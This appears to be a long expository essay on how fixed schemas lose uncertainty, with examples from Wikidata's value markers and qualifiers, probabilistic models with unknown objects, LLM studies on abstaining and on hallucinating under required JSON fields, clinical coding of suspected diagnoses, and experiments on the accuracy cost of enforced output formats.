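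The developer can instead give each field a status, such as "known", "unknown", "none", "not applicable" or "not considered", and require a value only when the status is "known". A type check can enforce that rule, but it can't verify that the agent tested the switches before it wrote "none".

Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, has two markers of this kind. A statement can give a property a specific value, some unspecified value or no value (Lima, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024, *KIF*). "Some value" covers a case where a switch failed but nobody has identified which one. "No value" has to cover both a search that found nothing and a field that doesn't apply. In a discussion of the wording on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track problems, someone suggested explaining "no value" as a value that can't exist, which fits only a field that doesn't apply.

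Specialists confuse the markers too. A reviewer for the Semantic Web Journal pointed out that a draft study of Wikidata seemed to describe "unknown value" while its code counted "no value". Other software also has to support the markers. The Wikimedia Phabricator bug report *Can't choose "some value" or "no value"* describes an image editor that offered both markers for most properties but not for points in time, so a contributor couldn't record that a time was unknown.

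### An unknown number of culprits

A status can mark a missing value in a field, but sometimes the agent doesn't know how many things it is describing. For example, two alerts might come from two faulty hosts or from the same one. A program will count two hosts if the agent writes two host entries, and one if the agent merges them.

According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the problem arises because closed languages such as SQL assume that different names refer to different objects and that only the named objects exist. BLOG (Bayesian logic), a language for probability models, drops both assumptions. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (*BLOG*, 2005) designed it for worlds with unknown objects and uncertain identities.

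Ferris's slides, also titled *BLOG*, illustrate it with an urn that contains an unknown number of blue and green balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error and puts it back. The questions are how many balls the urn contains and whether the same ball came out twice. The two alerts pose the same problem, and a model for them, in simplified notation, could be:

```
number of faulty hosts    ~   1 or 2, equally likely
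system(host)              ~   Linux or Windows, equally likely
source(alert)             ~   any faulty host, equally likely
reported system(alert)    =   system(source(alert)) with probability 0.8, otherwise the other system
```

The first line is a number statement, which adds objects to the world instead of describing existing ones. If there is one faulty host, both alerts come from it. If there are two, the alerts share a source half the time. The probability of a shared source is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 before the program reads the alerts.

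Two alerts from the same host report the same system with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and alerts from different hosts do so with probability 0.5. If the reports match, the probability of a shared source rises to (0.75 × 0.68)/(0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.80. The same method gives the other results:

| Systems the alerts report | Probability of a shared source | Probability of only one faulty host |
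|---|---|---|
| Not read yet | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The same | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Different | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The reports are still likely to share a source even when they differ, because either may be wrong. The program never has to decide whether to merge the entries.

Even small models of this kind describe many worlds. An example in *Unifying Logic and Probability* has one to three regions, each with up to four houses. Each region may have an earthquake, and each house may have a burglary, a ringing alarm, both or neither. A house has four possible states, so a region has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682. One, two or three regions give 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds.

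BLOG gives every object an origin, such as "the third house in the second region", so the program can build each world in only one way. The world's probability is then the product of the probabilities of the choices made in building it. Without origins, the program would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of choices that leads to the same world.

A model doesn't need to limit the number of objects. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) gives the number of balls a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so the probability of ten or more is about 8%. But this freedom makes models harder to check and use. No program can decide in every case whether a BLOG model is well formed, although simple tests can confirm that many are. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012) reported that general inference methods for such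 models were far less efficient than those for more restricted languages, but that their own method was much faster on several test cases.

BLOG also requires someone to declare the types of object and how their properties depend on each other. The alert model can represent a second faulty host that nobody has named, but not a cleaner who pulled out a plug. To record a new kind of cause, the agent still needs an entry such as "other" with a text field, like the notes doctors write when no diagnostic code fits.

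### When no listed value fits

A closed list can fail because the right value is missing or because the agent lacks the evidence to choose one. In the first case the agent should record "other", which means that the cause is not on the list, and in the second "unknown", which leaves the cause open. Recent experiments have tested both situations.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Models could choose a remaining option or write ABSTAIN, and the main prompt told them to abstain if no option was valid. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option in 9.9% of responses, Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7% and GPT-4.1-nano in 52.2%.

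Not knowing the mathematics can't explain all of these errors. Kim and Jung also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. The instructions made a large difference on these questions:

| Model | Told only about the penalty | Also told about uncertainty | Also told that no option may be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
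| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Changing the penalty for a wrong choice from 0.5 to 2 points barely affected the results. But a right answer still earned 4 points, so to maximize its expected score, a model should have guessed whenever it gave an option more than a one-in-five chance under a 1-point penalty, or more than a one-in-three chance under a 2-point penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models would respond if a wrong value lost many more points than a right one earned.

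Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the second situation. Thirteen models received a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe the public reaction. They answered in prose, in JSON that permitted "insufficient_evidence" or null, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of responses that invented a reaction:

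| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. The results for GPT-5.5 strongly support this, because its prose answers almost always acknowledged that it had no evidence. Most of the open models also invented a reaction in prose, so the form can explain little of their failure. The low figures for Opus and Haiku when the form gave them no way to decline come mostly from responses that broke the schema. Haiku refused in prose all 40 times and Opus 39 times out of 53. A program expecting JSON would treat these refusals as crashes.

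Constrained decoding would block such refusals, but Usman tried it only on open models. Five of them, run 40 times each, could write "insufficient_evidence" or null, but none did so in the three fields that described the reaction. They used the option twelve times for the level of controversy. Usman suggests that the models avoided the option where using it would have meant giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they failed to detect that the evidence was missing, since all five had invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers.

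The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to summarise support calls that had no transcripts. It chose a customer sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials, but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. Usman recommends adding an option for missing information to every required closed list and testing whether the model uses it. Both of Usman's tests used artificial documents, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real records.

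The wording of the extra option can matter too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways (2025)* tested two wordings for the last of five options. When that option was always correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 17% with "Something else" and 32% with "None of the above". With eleven options, the wording made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this is only a reason to test the wording.

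Some prompts hide missing information by having the model fill in a value anyway. When the model can't read a required field from an image, the prompt in *SO-Bench (2025)* tells it to enter the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first value on the closed list. A missing string becomes "#", which a program can recognise as a placeholder. But if "database" comes first in a list of causes, every report with an unreadable cause will be recorded as a database fault.

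### What happens when users extend the schema

Wikidata lets its contributors attach qualifiers, which are extra pairs of a property and a value, to any statement. A founding date for Rome can have the qualifier "circa", and the name of the Cyrillic script's creator can have the qualifier "hypothesis". Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found qualifiers on about 332 million of 1.6 billion statements, or 20%. They sorted the 300 most important ones into four groups:

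| Group | Example | What the qualifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Start time, end time | Limits when or where the statement holds |
| Epistemic | Circa, hypothesis, disputed | Marks the statement as imprecise, uncertain or contested |
| Structural | The filter used to measure a star's brightness | Completes a value that has several parts |
| Additional | Series ordinal | Adds a detail without changing the meaning |

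A program can't tell these groups apart by the type of value, because start times, end times, earliest dates and latest dates are all dates. A start time and an end time mean that the statement held throughout the period, whereas an earliest date and a latest date, such as 428 and 427 BCE for Plato's birth, mean that a single event happened at some point between them.

Contributors often had little guidance. Only 148 of the 300 qualifiers had a description that mentioned their use as qualifiers. Contributors used about 880 properties as qualifiers against Wikidata's rules, compared with 1,357 that the rules allowed. The qualifier "publisher" means the source of the figure when it qualifies a population, but the owner of the website when it qualifies a web address.

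Contributors can also rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata's software repeats some statements in a simplified form that is easier to query, leaving out deprecated statements and any normal ones whose property also has a preferred statement. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* gives the example of a painting once attributed to Raphael. That attribution is ranked normal, and the simplified form omits it because an attribution to Gianfrancesco Penni is preferred. The statement linking *The Scream* to Expressionism is also ranked normal, but it counts as plain fact. A program therefore can't interpret "normal" without reading the other statements about the same property.

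The simplified form also drops every qualifier. Lima and colleagues describe a statement that the dose of benzene that kills half the animals tested is 4,700 milligrams per kilogram, give or take 1, for laboratory mice that swallow it. The simplified form keeps only the number 4700. Another statement gives 88, and a program that reads only the simplified form cannot tell which unit, species or route of exposure applies to either number.

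People don't always record doubts, even when there is a place for them. Only 0.4% of Wikidata's records of visual artworks mention a debate about who made the work, compared with 8.5% in the RKD images collection of Dutch art. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* suggests that Wikidata's difficult and ambiguous procedures may explain the gap. But the RKD deliberately collects contested and rejected attributions, so the two collections would probably differ even if Wikidata were easier to use.

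Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, criticise Wikidata's ranks and uncertainty markers as coarse and largely informal, because each application has to decide what they imply. They propose a formal alternative that gives "X believes", "X proves" and "X supposes" different logical consequences. Identity is also a problem here. If Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, a program shouldn't infer that she believes Clark Kent can fly, even though Superman is Clark Kent. Vitali and Pasqual have built a prototype that reasons under such rules.

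### How extensions change a simple query

Suppose an overseer wants to count the incidents that had no network fault. With a required cause from a closed list, a program counts the records where the cause isn't "network". Each extension adds something that the program has to check:

| What the schema also accepts | What the program has to check |
|---|---|
| "Other" and "unknown" | It may count "other" but not "unknown" |
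| Several causes | None is "network", and the list is complete |
| Entries that may describe the same incident | Whether it is counting one incident twice |
| Qualifiers that users add | Whether any qualifier limits, doubts or denies the stated cause |

The developer can write the first two checks once. The third may need a probability model, and the developer must update the last whenever someone adds a qualifier. The shorter program for the original schema would still run on the extended records, but it would count "unknown" as proof that there was no network fault.

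A partial remedy would use Falquet and Aljalbout's groups of qualifiers. The schema could require the person or agent adding a new qualifier to state whether it changes the meaning of the entry. A program could then ignore an unfamiliar qualifier that only adds a detail, and send the record to a person if the qualifier changes the meaning. This works only if qualifiers are classified correctly, and some of Wikidata's belong to different groups depending on the statement. For example, "country" limits where a statement about a headquarters holds, but only adds a detail to a statement about a place of birth.

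## What doctors write beside the code when the code does not fit

For decades, doctors have chosen codes from a closed standard list, with a text field beside it where they can add or change words. A developer who adds "notes" to the outage record creates the same arrangement. Colleagues read both the codes and the text, but research and hospital programs often use only the codes. Medical records are probably the best-observed case of people reasoning through a fixed schema, and they show what people write in the text field.

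### Edited diagnoses in Dutch hospitals

In most Dutch hospitals, doctors pick the diagnoses on a patient's problem list (the current and past conditions that matter for care) from a national thesaurus. Each entry has a code and a default description, and the doctor can edit the description without changing the code. Klappe, van Putten and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality*, wrote a program that searches edited descriptions for words of doubt, for "left" and "right", and for dates. They ran it on one Amsterdam hospital's records and on later records from five hospitals, including the Amsterdam one:

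| | Amsterdam, 2017 | Five hospitals, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded diagnoses | 288,935 | 1,035,059 |
| Diagnoses with an edited description | 73,280 (25.4%) | 175,210 (16.9%) |
| Edits that added a side of the body | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Edits that added doubt | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Edits that added a date | 15.2% | 9.8% |
| Edits that removed doubt | 1.0% | 1.3% |

In many edits, doctors added details that a designer could have foreseen. The most frequent edit added "right eye" to "cataract", and Klappe and colleagues suggest showing a left-or-right checkbox for such conditions.

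Edits that add doubt are more serious because they contradict the code. If a doctor picks "glaucoma" and changes the description to "suspected glaucoma", a search by code returns the patient as a confirmed case. The thesaurus had a separate entry for "suspected glaucoma" but none for "suspected hypertension". A doctor who wanted to list suspected hypertension under a hypertension code therefore had to choose the one for the confirmed disease and put the doubt in the text. Wikidata's simplified form loses qualifiers in the same way.

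Removing doubt in the description causes the opposite error. A patient with the code for "suspected glaucoma" and the description "glaucoma" may have confirmed disease, but a search for confirmed cases by code would miss them. The doctor may have updated the description after a test without changing the code, but the data don't include the reasons for edits.

Edits that added doubt made up about 1.7% of all coded diagnoses in the five hospitals and 4.2% in Amsterdam, but they were spread very unevenly across specialties. In clinical genetics, which screens people for inherited conditions, 5,287 of 5,655 edited descriptions (93.5%) added doubt, compared with 0.4% in audiology. Clinical genetics accounts for about 30% of the added doubt in the five hospitals, and without it the share of edits that added doubt falls from 9.9% to 7.1%. Someone using the codes to count inherited diseases therefore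 could not rely on a low average error rate.

To check the program, two of the researchers labelled about a thousand edited descriptions from each dataset by hand. In the five-hospital sample, the program found 86.3% of the descriptions that added doubt, and 88.9% of those it flagged as adding doubt did so. It found only 8 of the 14 that removed doubt. The percentages in the table allow for the program's errors.

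Some of the program's mistakes would be hard for any program that reads notes to avoid. Under the code for stomach ache, a doctor had written "stomach ache, suspected flu". The program marked the stomach ache as doubtful, although the doctor was unsure only about the flu, which had no code in that entry. The researchers also left out the word "request", because a doctor might be requesting either a test to confirm the diagnosis or a treatment for a disease already confirmed.

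### Summary codes in British general practice

The code implies too much in the Dutch examples, but British family doctors often choose one that implies very little. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier work in which many of these doctors described choosing a "summary" code for the consultation and using the text to record complexity, changing circumstances, severity and uncertainty.

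*What evidence is there for a delay in diagnostic coding of RA* (Ford, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an entry coded "Patient reviewed". The text beside the code reports pain in the shoulders and hands, adds that it is "more likely to be Rh A" (rheumatoid arthritis), and mentions an upcoming appointment with a specialist. A program that processes only the code can extract the fact that someone saw the patient, but not the leading explanation for the pain.

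Ford, Nicholson and colleagues (2013), in *Optimising the use of electronic health records to estimate the incidence*, searched for related words in the earlier records of 6,387 patients who had all eventually received a code for rheumatoid arthritis. For 14% of patients, terms for inflammatory arthritis appeared in the text without any matching code, and for 17% the same was true of synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining. The words were most often under the codes "letter from specialist" or "seen in rheumatology clinic". Some were under "suspected condition", a code that records the doctor's doubt but not the suspected condition, which appears only in the text.

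These figures may be too high, because a keyword search counts "no evidence of synovitis" as synovitis and "mother had a polyarthropathy" as the patient's own condition. For the 2016 study, medical students therefore read all the text for 294 of the patients, though they did not mark negation either. In 64 cases (22%), the text mentioned drugs that normally only a rheumatologist starts, and did so more than two weeks before a doctor coded the diagnosis. In this group, the text first mentioned rheumatoid arthritis a median of 214.5 days before the code, compared with 14 days for the other patients.

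Ford and colleagues read this as strong evidence of late coding, but they also note that the disease varies a lot, and specialists may have started the drugs on a working diagnosis that they confirmed months later. In that case, the missing code accurately reflected an unsettled diagnosis, and only the text showed that doctors were considering it. The records date from 2005 to 2008, and coding has probably improved since then.

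### Doctors code what they think matters

Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016), in *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*, found that doctors did not leave findings uncoded at random. If they had, a researcher could correct for the gaps. The study compared records of visible blood in the urine, jaundice and abdominal pain in patients in the year before a diagnosis of bladder or pancreatic cancer with those of similar patients without that cancer. Of the 20,958 records, 38% were in the text only.

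Jaundice is a warning sign of pancreatic cancer. Among patients with jaundice, the codes missed 30% of those who turned out to have this cancer and about two-thirds of the comparison patients, so jaundice without cancer looked rarer than it was. The estimated chance that a patient with jaundice had pancreatic cancer was 12.8% using codes alone and 6.3% after adding the text, although both figures are imprecise because only 31 comparison patients had jaundice at all. For blood in the urine and bladder cancer, the estimate fell from 4.0% to 2.9%. For abdominal pain, a vaguer symptom, it hardly changed.

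Price and colleagues conclude that doctors tend to code the symptoms they consider significant and leave the others in the text. Part of the gap could arise because the researchers counted a patient as coded if any one of up to five visits had a code, which gave patients who came back more often more chances. But that can't easily explain why the pattern reversed for the unrelated cancer. Among patients with blood in the urine, the codes missed 49% of those with pancreatic cancer and 38% of their comparison group. *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* (2026) also reports that high-risk symptoms commonly had codes in patients with cancer, while lower-risk ones were often only in the text.

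An agent could create the same bias by entering findings that fit its current explanation in typed fields and putting the rest under "notes". An overseer who counted the typed findings would overestimate the support for that explanation, and checking for empty fields would not reveal the problem.

### Which words of doubt become codes

In hospitals, specialist coders often assign the codes from what doctors have written, so they have to decide how to code a phrase like "likely pneumonia". Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, report that coders in the UK may accept "probable" but not "likely" or "query".

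The American rule for hospital inpatients is more permissive. If the diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "likely", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", the coder should "code the condition as if it existed or was established", as quoted in RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. The rule doesn't apply to outpatients or to doctors' own bills. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) has a separate section for outpatient coding.

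The same two words can therefore produce a code for pneumonia in an American ward but not in a British one. Each rule makes coding more consistent where it applies, which is the stated aim of the NHS's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition*. But an uncertain diagnosis coded under the American inpatient rule looks the same as a confirmed one. The rules also depend on doctors choosing these words carefully, and Chen and colleagues point out that "likely" and "probable" mean different things to different people.

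Doctors may also express no doubt even when they are free to do so. Chen and colleagues examined 850 admission forms from a London hospital, completed in March 2019, that had a free-text field for the "working diagnosis". Of the 420 forms with a single diagnosis, 309 (74%) contained no word of doubt. Some of these entries, such as "chest pain", only repeated a symptom or a laboratory result and needed none. Even if every entry of that kind was unqualified, at least 226 of the 337 named conditions (67%) were too.

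On the other 430 forms, doctors had listed several diagnoses, and 80% of these lists contained some expression of doubt. The researchers could not analyse the lists further, because a list might name several conditions that the patient had or several candidates for one condition. This ambiguity led experienced doctors to interpret the same entries differently. An entry of "database, network" in the outage record is ambiguous in the same way.

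### When the code and the text are both wrong

*Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* (Chuang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the written notes are more accurate than the code for gum disease, which dentists grade in stages. It compares the coded diagnosis with the one a language model extracted from the notes, using 4,542 visits to two university dental centres. For a sample of patients, two specialists reviewed the charts and agreed on a reference diagnosis.

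| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a coded diagnosis | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Visits with a written diagnosis | 84.5% | 34.7% |
| Visits with neither | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Same stage, where both were present | 88% | 77% |
| Coded stage matched the specialists | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Written stage matched the specialists | 50.9% | 51.6% |

Neither the codes nor the notes were reliably complete, and each matched the specialists only about half the time. The differences in accuracy between them were not statistically significant. The notes did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, clearly at the second centre and less certainly at the first, so their errors were probably smaller.

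The code and the text agreed much more often than either agreed with the specialists. If the reviewed charts were typical, the code and the text gave the same wrong stage in more than 40% of the first centre's visits that had both. An overseer who checked the typed field against the note beside it would miss all of these errors, so agreement between two entries by the same author is weak evidence that either is right.

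When the code and the notes disagreed, the code gave the milder stage in 67.9% of cases. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the record understates the patient's disease, but they never checked the disagreements against the specialists' diagnoses, so the notes could have overstated it. The staging system was also only a few years old in 2021, so some errors may come from dentists still learning it.

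### What the records leave open

These studies are good evidence of where doctors recorded their doubts and what a program misses if it reads only the codes. They can't measure doubt that nobody recorded. The 309 unqualified diagnoses in London could reflect confident doctors, easy cases or doctors who were unsure and in a hurry. Chen and colleagues could not link the forms to the final diagnoses, so they can't say whether the confidence was justified.

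The studies also can't show that the code list caused doctors to write their doubt in the text. The Dutch figures for added doubt cover only edited descriptions, so they leave out doctors who picked "suspected glaucoma" and didn't change it. A fairer test would compare conditions that have a "suspected" entry with similar conditions that don't. Better still, some hospitals could add "suspected hypertension" to the list and others not, and researchers could count how often doctors in each group wrote the doubt by hand. Ford and colleagues name several other reasons for missing codes, including stigma, lack of time, poor training and information lost between hospital and family doctor.

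Payment can also influence coding. British family doctors receive payments for recording the care of certain diseases in a standard way, but the scheme included rheumatoid arthritis only from 2013, after the period the arthritis studies cover. Ford and colleagues chose the disease partly because it was a hard case without such payments, and they warn that their results may not apply to diseases that have them. Codes affect reimbursement in hospitals too. A doctor or coder can therefore have a financial reason, unrelated to the evidence, to choose a definite code. A language model has no such financial incentive, although its training may favour completed fields for other reasons.

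Doctors also write mainly for themselves and their colleagues, who see "suspected" next to the code and can ask what it meant. The doubt is lost only when a program reuses the codes for another purpose. A program may be the first to read an agent's record, and if the agent discards its reasoning after each step, as Badhe and colleagues' agent does, nobody can later ask it what it meant. A doctor who finds no suitable code can usually explain the doubt in a letter or leave the diagnosis off the list, but a model under constrained decoding can express doubt in words only if the developer has given it a text field.

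## Giving a model free text before or inside the schema

A developer who gives the outage agent room for prose has to decide where the prose goes and when the model writes it. Text that comes before an answer can change the answer, while text that comes after it can only comment on it. A "notes" field at the end of the record, like the doctor's text beside the code, can't improve the entries above it. The main choices are:

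| Arrangement | What the model writes | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| No free text | Only the typed fields | The typed fields |
| Reasoning field first | A text field, then the typed fields | Both, in one record |
| Free reasoning, then reformatting | Ordinary prose, then the record, in a second call or later in the same reply | The record, and the prose if the developer saves it |
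| Separate thinking channel | Reasoning kept apart from the reply, then the record | The record, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning |

Most experiments compare these arrangements by counting right answers to questions in mathematics, science and logic.

### Answers with no room for working

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics test and varied what the JSON had to contain. The smallest schema had only an answer. The light one added a single reasoning field, the medium one asked for structured steps, and the heavy one had nested fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The percentages of right answers were:

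| Model | Prose | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

Adding one text field to the schema raised GPT-4o's score by more than 40 percentage points. The two Claude models did well even with the answer-only schema. Fan asked for the format in the prompt and did not constrain the decoder, so these models may have worked through the problem before starting the JSON.

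Function calling, in which a model answers by filling in the arguments of a call to a program, can prevent the model from writing out its reasoning first. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer this way, its replies contained only the arguments. It got 10% of the problems right, compared with 60% in prose, and its median reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote text and a function call together on 70 problems and also scored 57%.

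### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Adding a reasoning field to a schema does not always make a model as accurate as it is in free prose. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) used schemas with two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and still found that models reasoned worse than in free prose. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding and worked on better decoders. But a request for JSON could also change how a model reasons, even if the decoder blocks no tokens.

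Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects. They tested ten models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Their schemas put a reasoning field before the answer. For each combination, they compared a prose answer with one where the prompt asked for the format, and with one where the decoder also enforced it. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over tasks and formats:

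| Model | Accuracy in prose (%) | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
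| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights. The request lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6 when the rest of the prompt was the same. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without enforcement. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not eliminate the drop. The three newer closed models lost no points on average from the request, but Lee and colleagues caution that four closed models are too few for general conclusions.

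Enforcement can hurt a model that handles the request well, as it did with GPT-5.4 nano. With JSON, the model did about as well as in prose or better, apart from a two-point drop on the science questions. With an enforced XML grammar, its score on the mathematics problems fell by 59 points. Instead of doing the calculation, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. A type check would accept these because they are strings in the right place. With the same prompt and grammar, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

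The length of the replies may help explain why the request matters. Among about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the prose answer to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. A correct prose answer was least likely to become wrong in structured form when the two lengths were similar. The rate exceeded 40% when the structured answer was much shorter or much longer. A lack of room to reason can explain the errors only in the shorter answers.

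### Why Haiku lost 36 points in one study and none in another

Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with a format in Lee and colleagues' tests, but in Fan's main experiment on hard mathematics it fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. To check whether long instructions were to blame, Fan also wrote a detailed prose prompt that asked for the same contents as the heavy schema, without the JSON:

| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Heavy JSON |
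|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy fell 8 points with the detailed instructions and another 28 with the JSON. Much of the second drop came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Haiku reached the limit on 49% of its JSON replies, and 45 of the 49 truncated replies were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its accuracy in prose. Sonnet reached the limit much less often because it wrote less. On problems both models solved, Sonnet's median solution took 94 tokens and Haiku's took 665.

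Truncation doesn't explain the loss in GPT-4o-mini, which never reached the limit and improved only from 34% to 36% when the limit was raised. Fan proposes that writing valid JSON uses capacity a model needs for reasoning, leaving too little for the problem when the model is near its limits. The errors partly fit this explanation. Of the 35 problems that Haiku solved in prose but not in heavy JSON, 20 had missing reasoning steps, although some of these may be truncated replies. GPT-4o had 21 failures of the same kind, 12 of them due to arithmetic errors.

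The two studies mostly agree when their schemas are similar. Fan's light schema, which has a single reasoning field, is close to those Lee and colleagues used. Haiku scored 90.3% with it, against 86.0% in prose. A developer can therefore expect more trouble from a long, nested form than from JSON itself. However, Fan changed prompt length, the number of fields and nesting depth together, so the experiment can't show which of them hurt performance.

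The evidence that the heavy schema doesn't harm Sonnet is also weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the heavy schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its results in prose and with the light and medium schemas stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in how the provider served the model. Even if that is right, the heavy schema still harms the model that customers are using, because only the heavy-schema results fell. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, got 96.2% of 133 competition problems right in prose and 91.0% in JSON, a net difference of seven problems that is not statistically significant.

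### Reasoning first and formatting later

If models do worse because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Fan told models to think freely in one phase and write the JSON in the next. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, close to its 89.0% in prose, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in prose. GPT-4o scored higher with two phases (58.3%) than in prose (53.0%), perhaps because the two-phase prompt gave it more guidance than the short prose prompt.

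Lee and colleagues used two separate calls. They first asked the model for a plain answer without mentioning a format, then asked it to reformat that answer. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons for the open models and worsened it in 2. It takes an extra call and roughly twice as many tokens.

In 15 of the 18 combinations of open model and task, the answers reformatted in a second call were right more often than the original prose answers. Changing an answer's format shouldn't make it more accurate, so the second call may also have let the model correct mistakes, or made its answers easier to extract. Using the second call only to revise the answer in prose would show how much of the gain comes from separating answering from formatting.

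With a separate thinking channel, the model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad and then produces the record, all in one call. With thinking on, structured answers were within 4 points of prose answers in 17 of the 18 combinations. But thinking was less dependable than a second call. It made structured answers significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons, eight of them on the logic puzzles. It also didn't help when the output was prose. When Qwen3-8B had to write essays and similar texts in LaTeX, a judging model scored them 13.7 points lower without thinking and 11.9 points lower with it. Two calls reduced the loss to 6.1 points.

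A decoder can also let the model reason freely, then enforce the schema in the same reply once the model produces a trigger token. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) calls this method In-Writing. A common symbol such as an opening brace would be a poor trigger, because the model might write one while reasoning and the decoder would then cut the reasoning short. The paper therefore uses the model's end-of-text marker. When the model produces this marker, the decoder makes it add the record instead of stopping. This takes 5 to 20 extra tokens and guarantees a valid record without a second call.

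### Whether constrained decoding does harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argued in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) that enforcing a schema is harmless if the comparison is fair. Their proof holds the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed. Blocking forbidden tokens then scales up the probabilities of the others, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same, provided the schema allows that answer.

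In the outage example at the start, blocking openings such as "either" doubled the probability of "database", which helps if that is the right entry. But if the logs support only an "either" answer, blocking it cuts the probability of a faithful entry from as much as 0.5 to zero. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose correct answer is a doubt that the schema can't hold. It also doesn't cover rules that restrict the reasoning text itself, where Nguyen and colleagues say the effect can be positive or negative.

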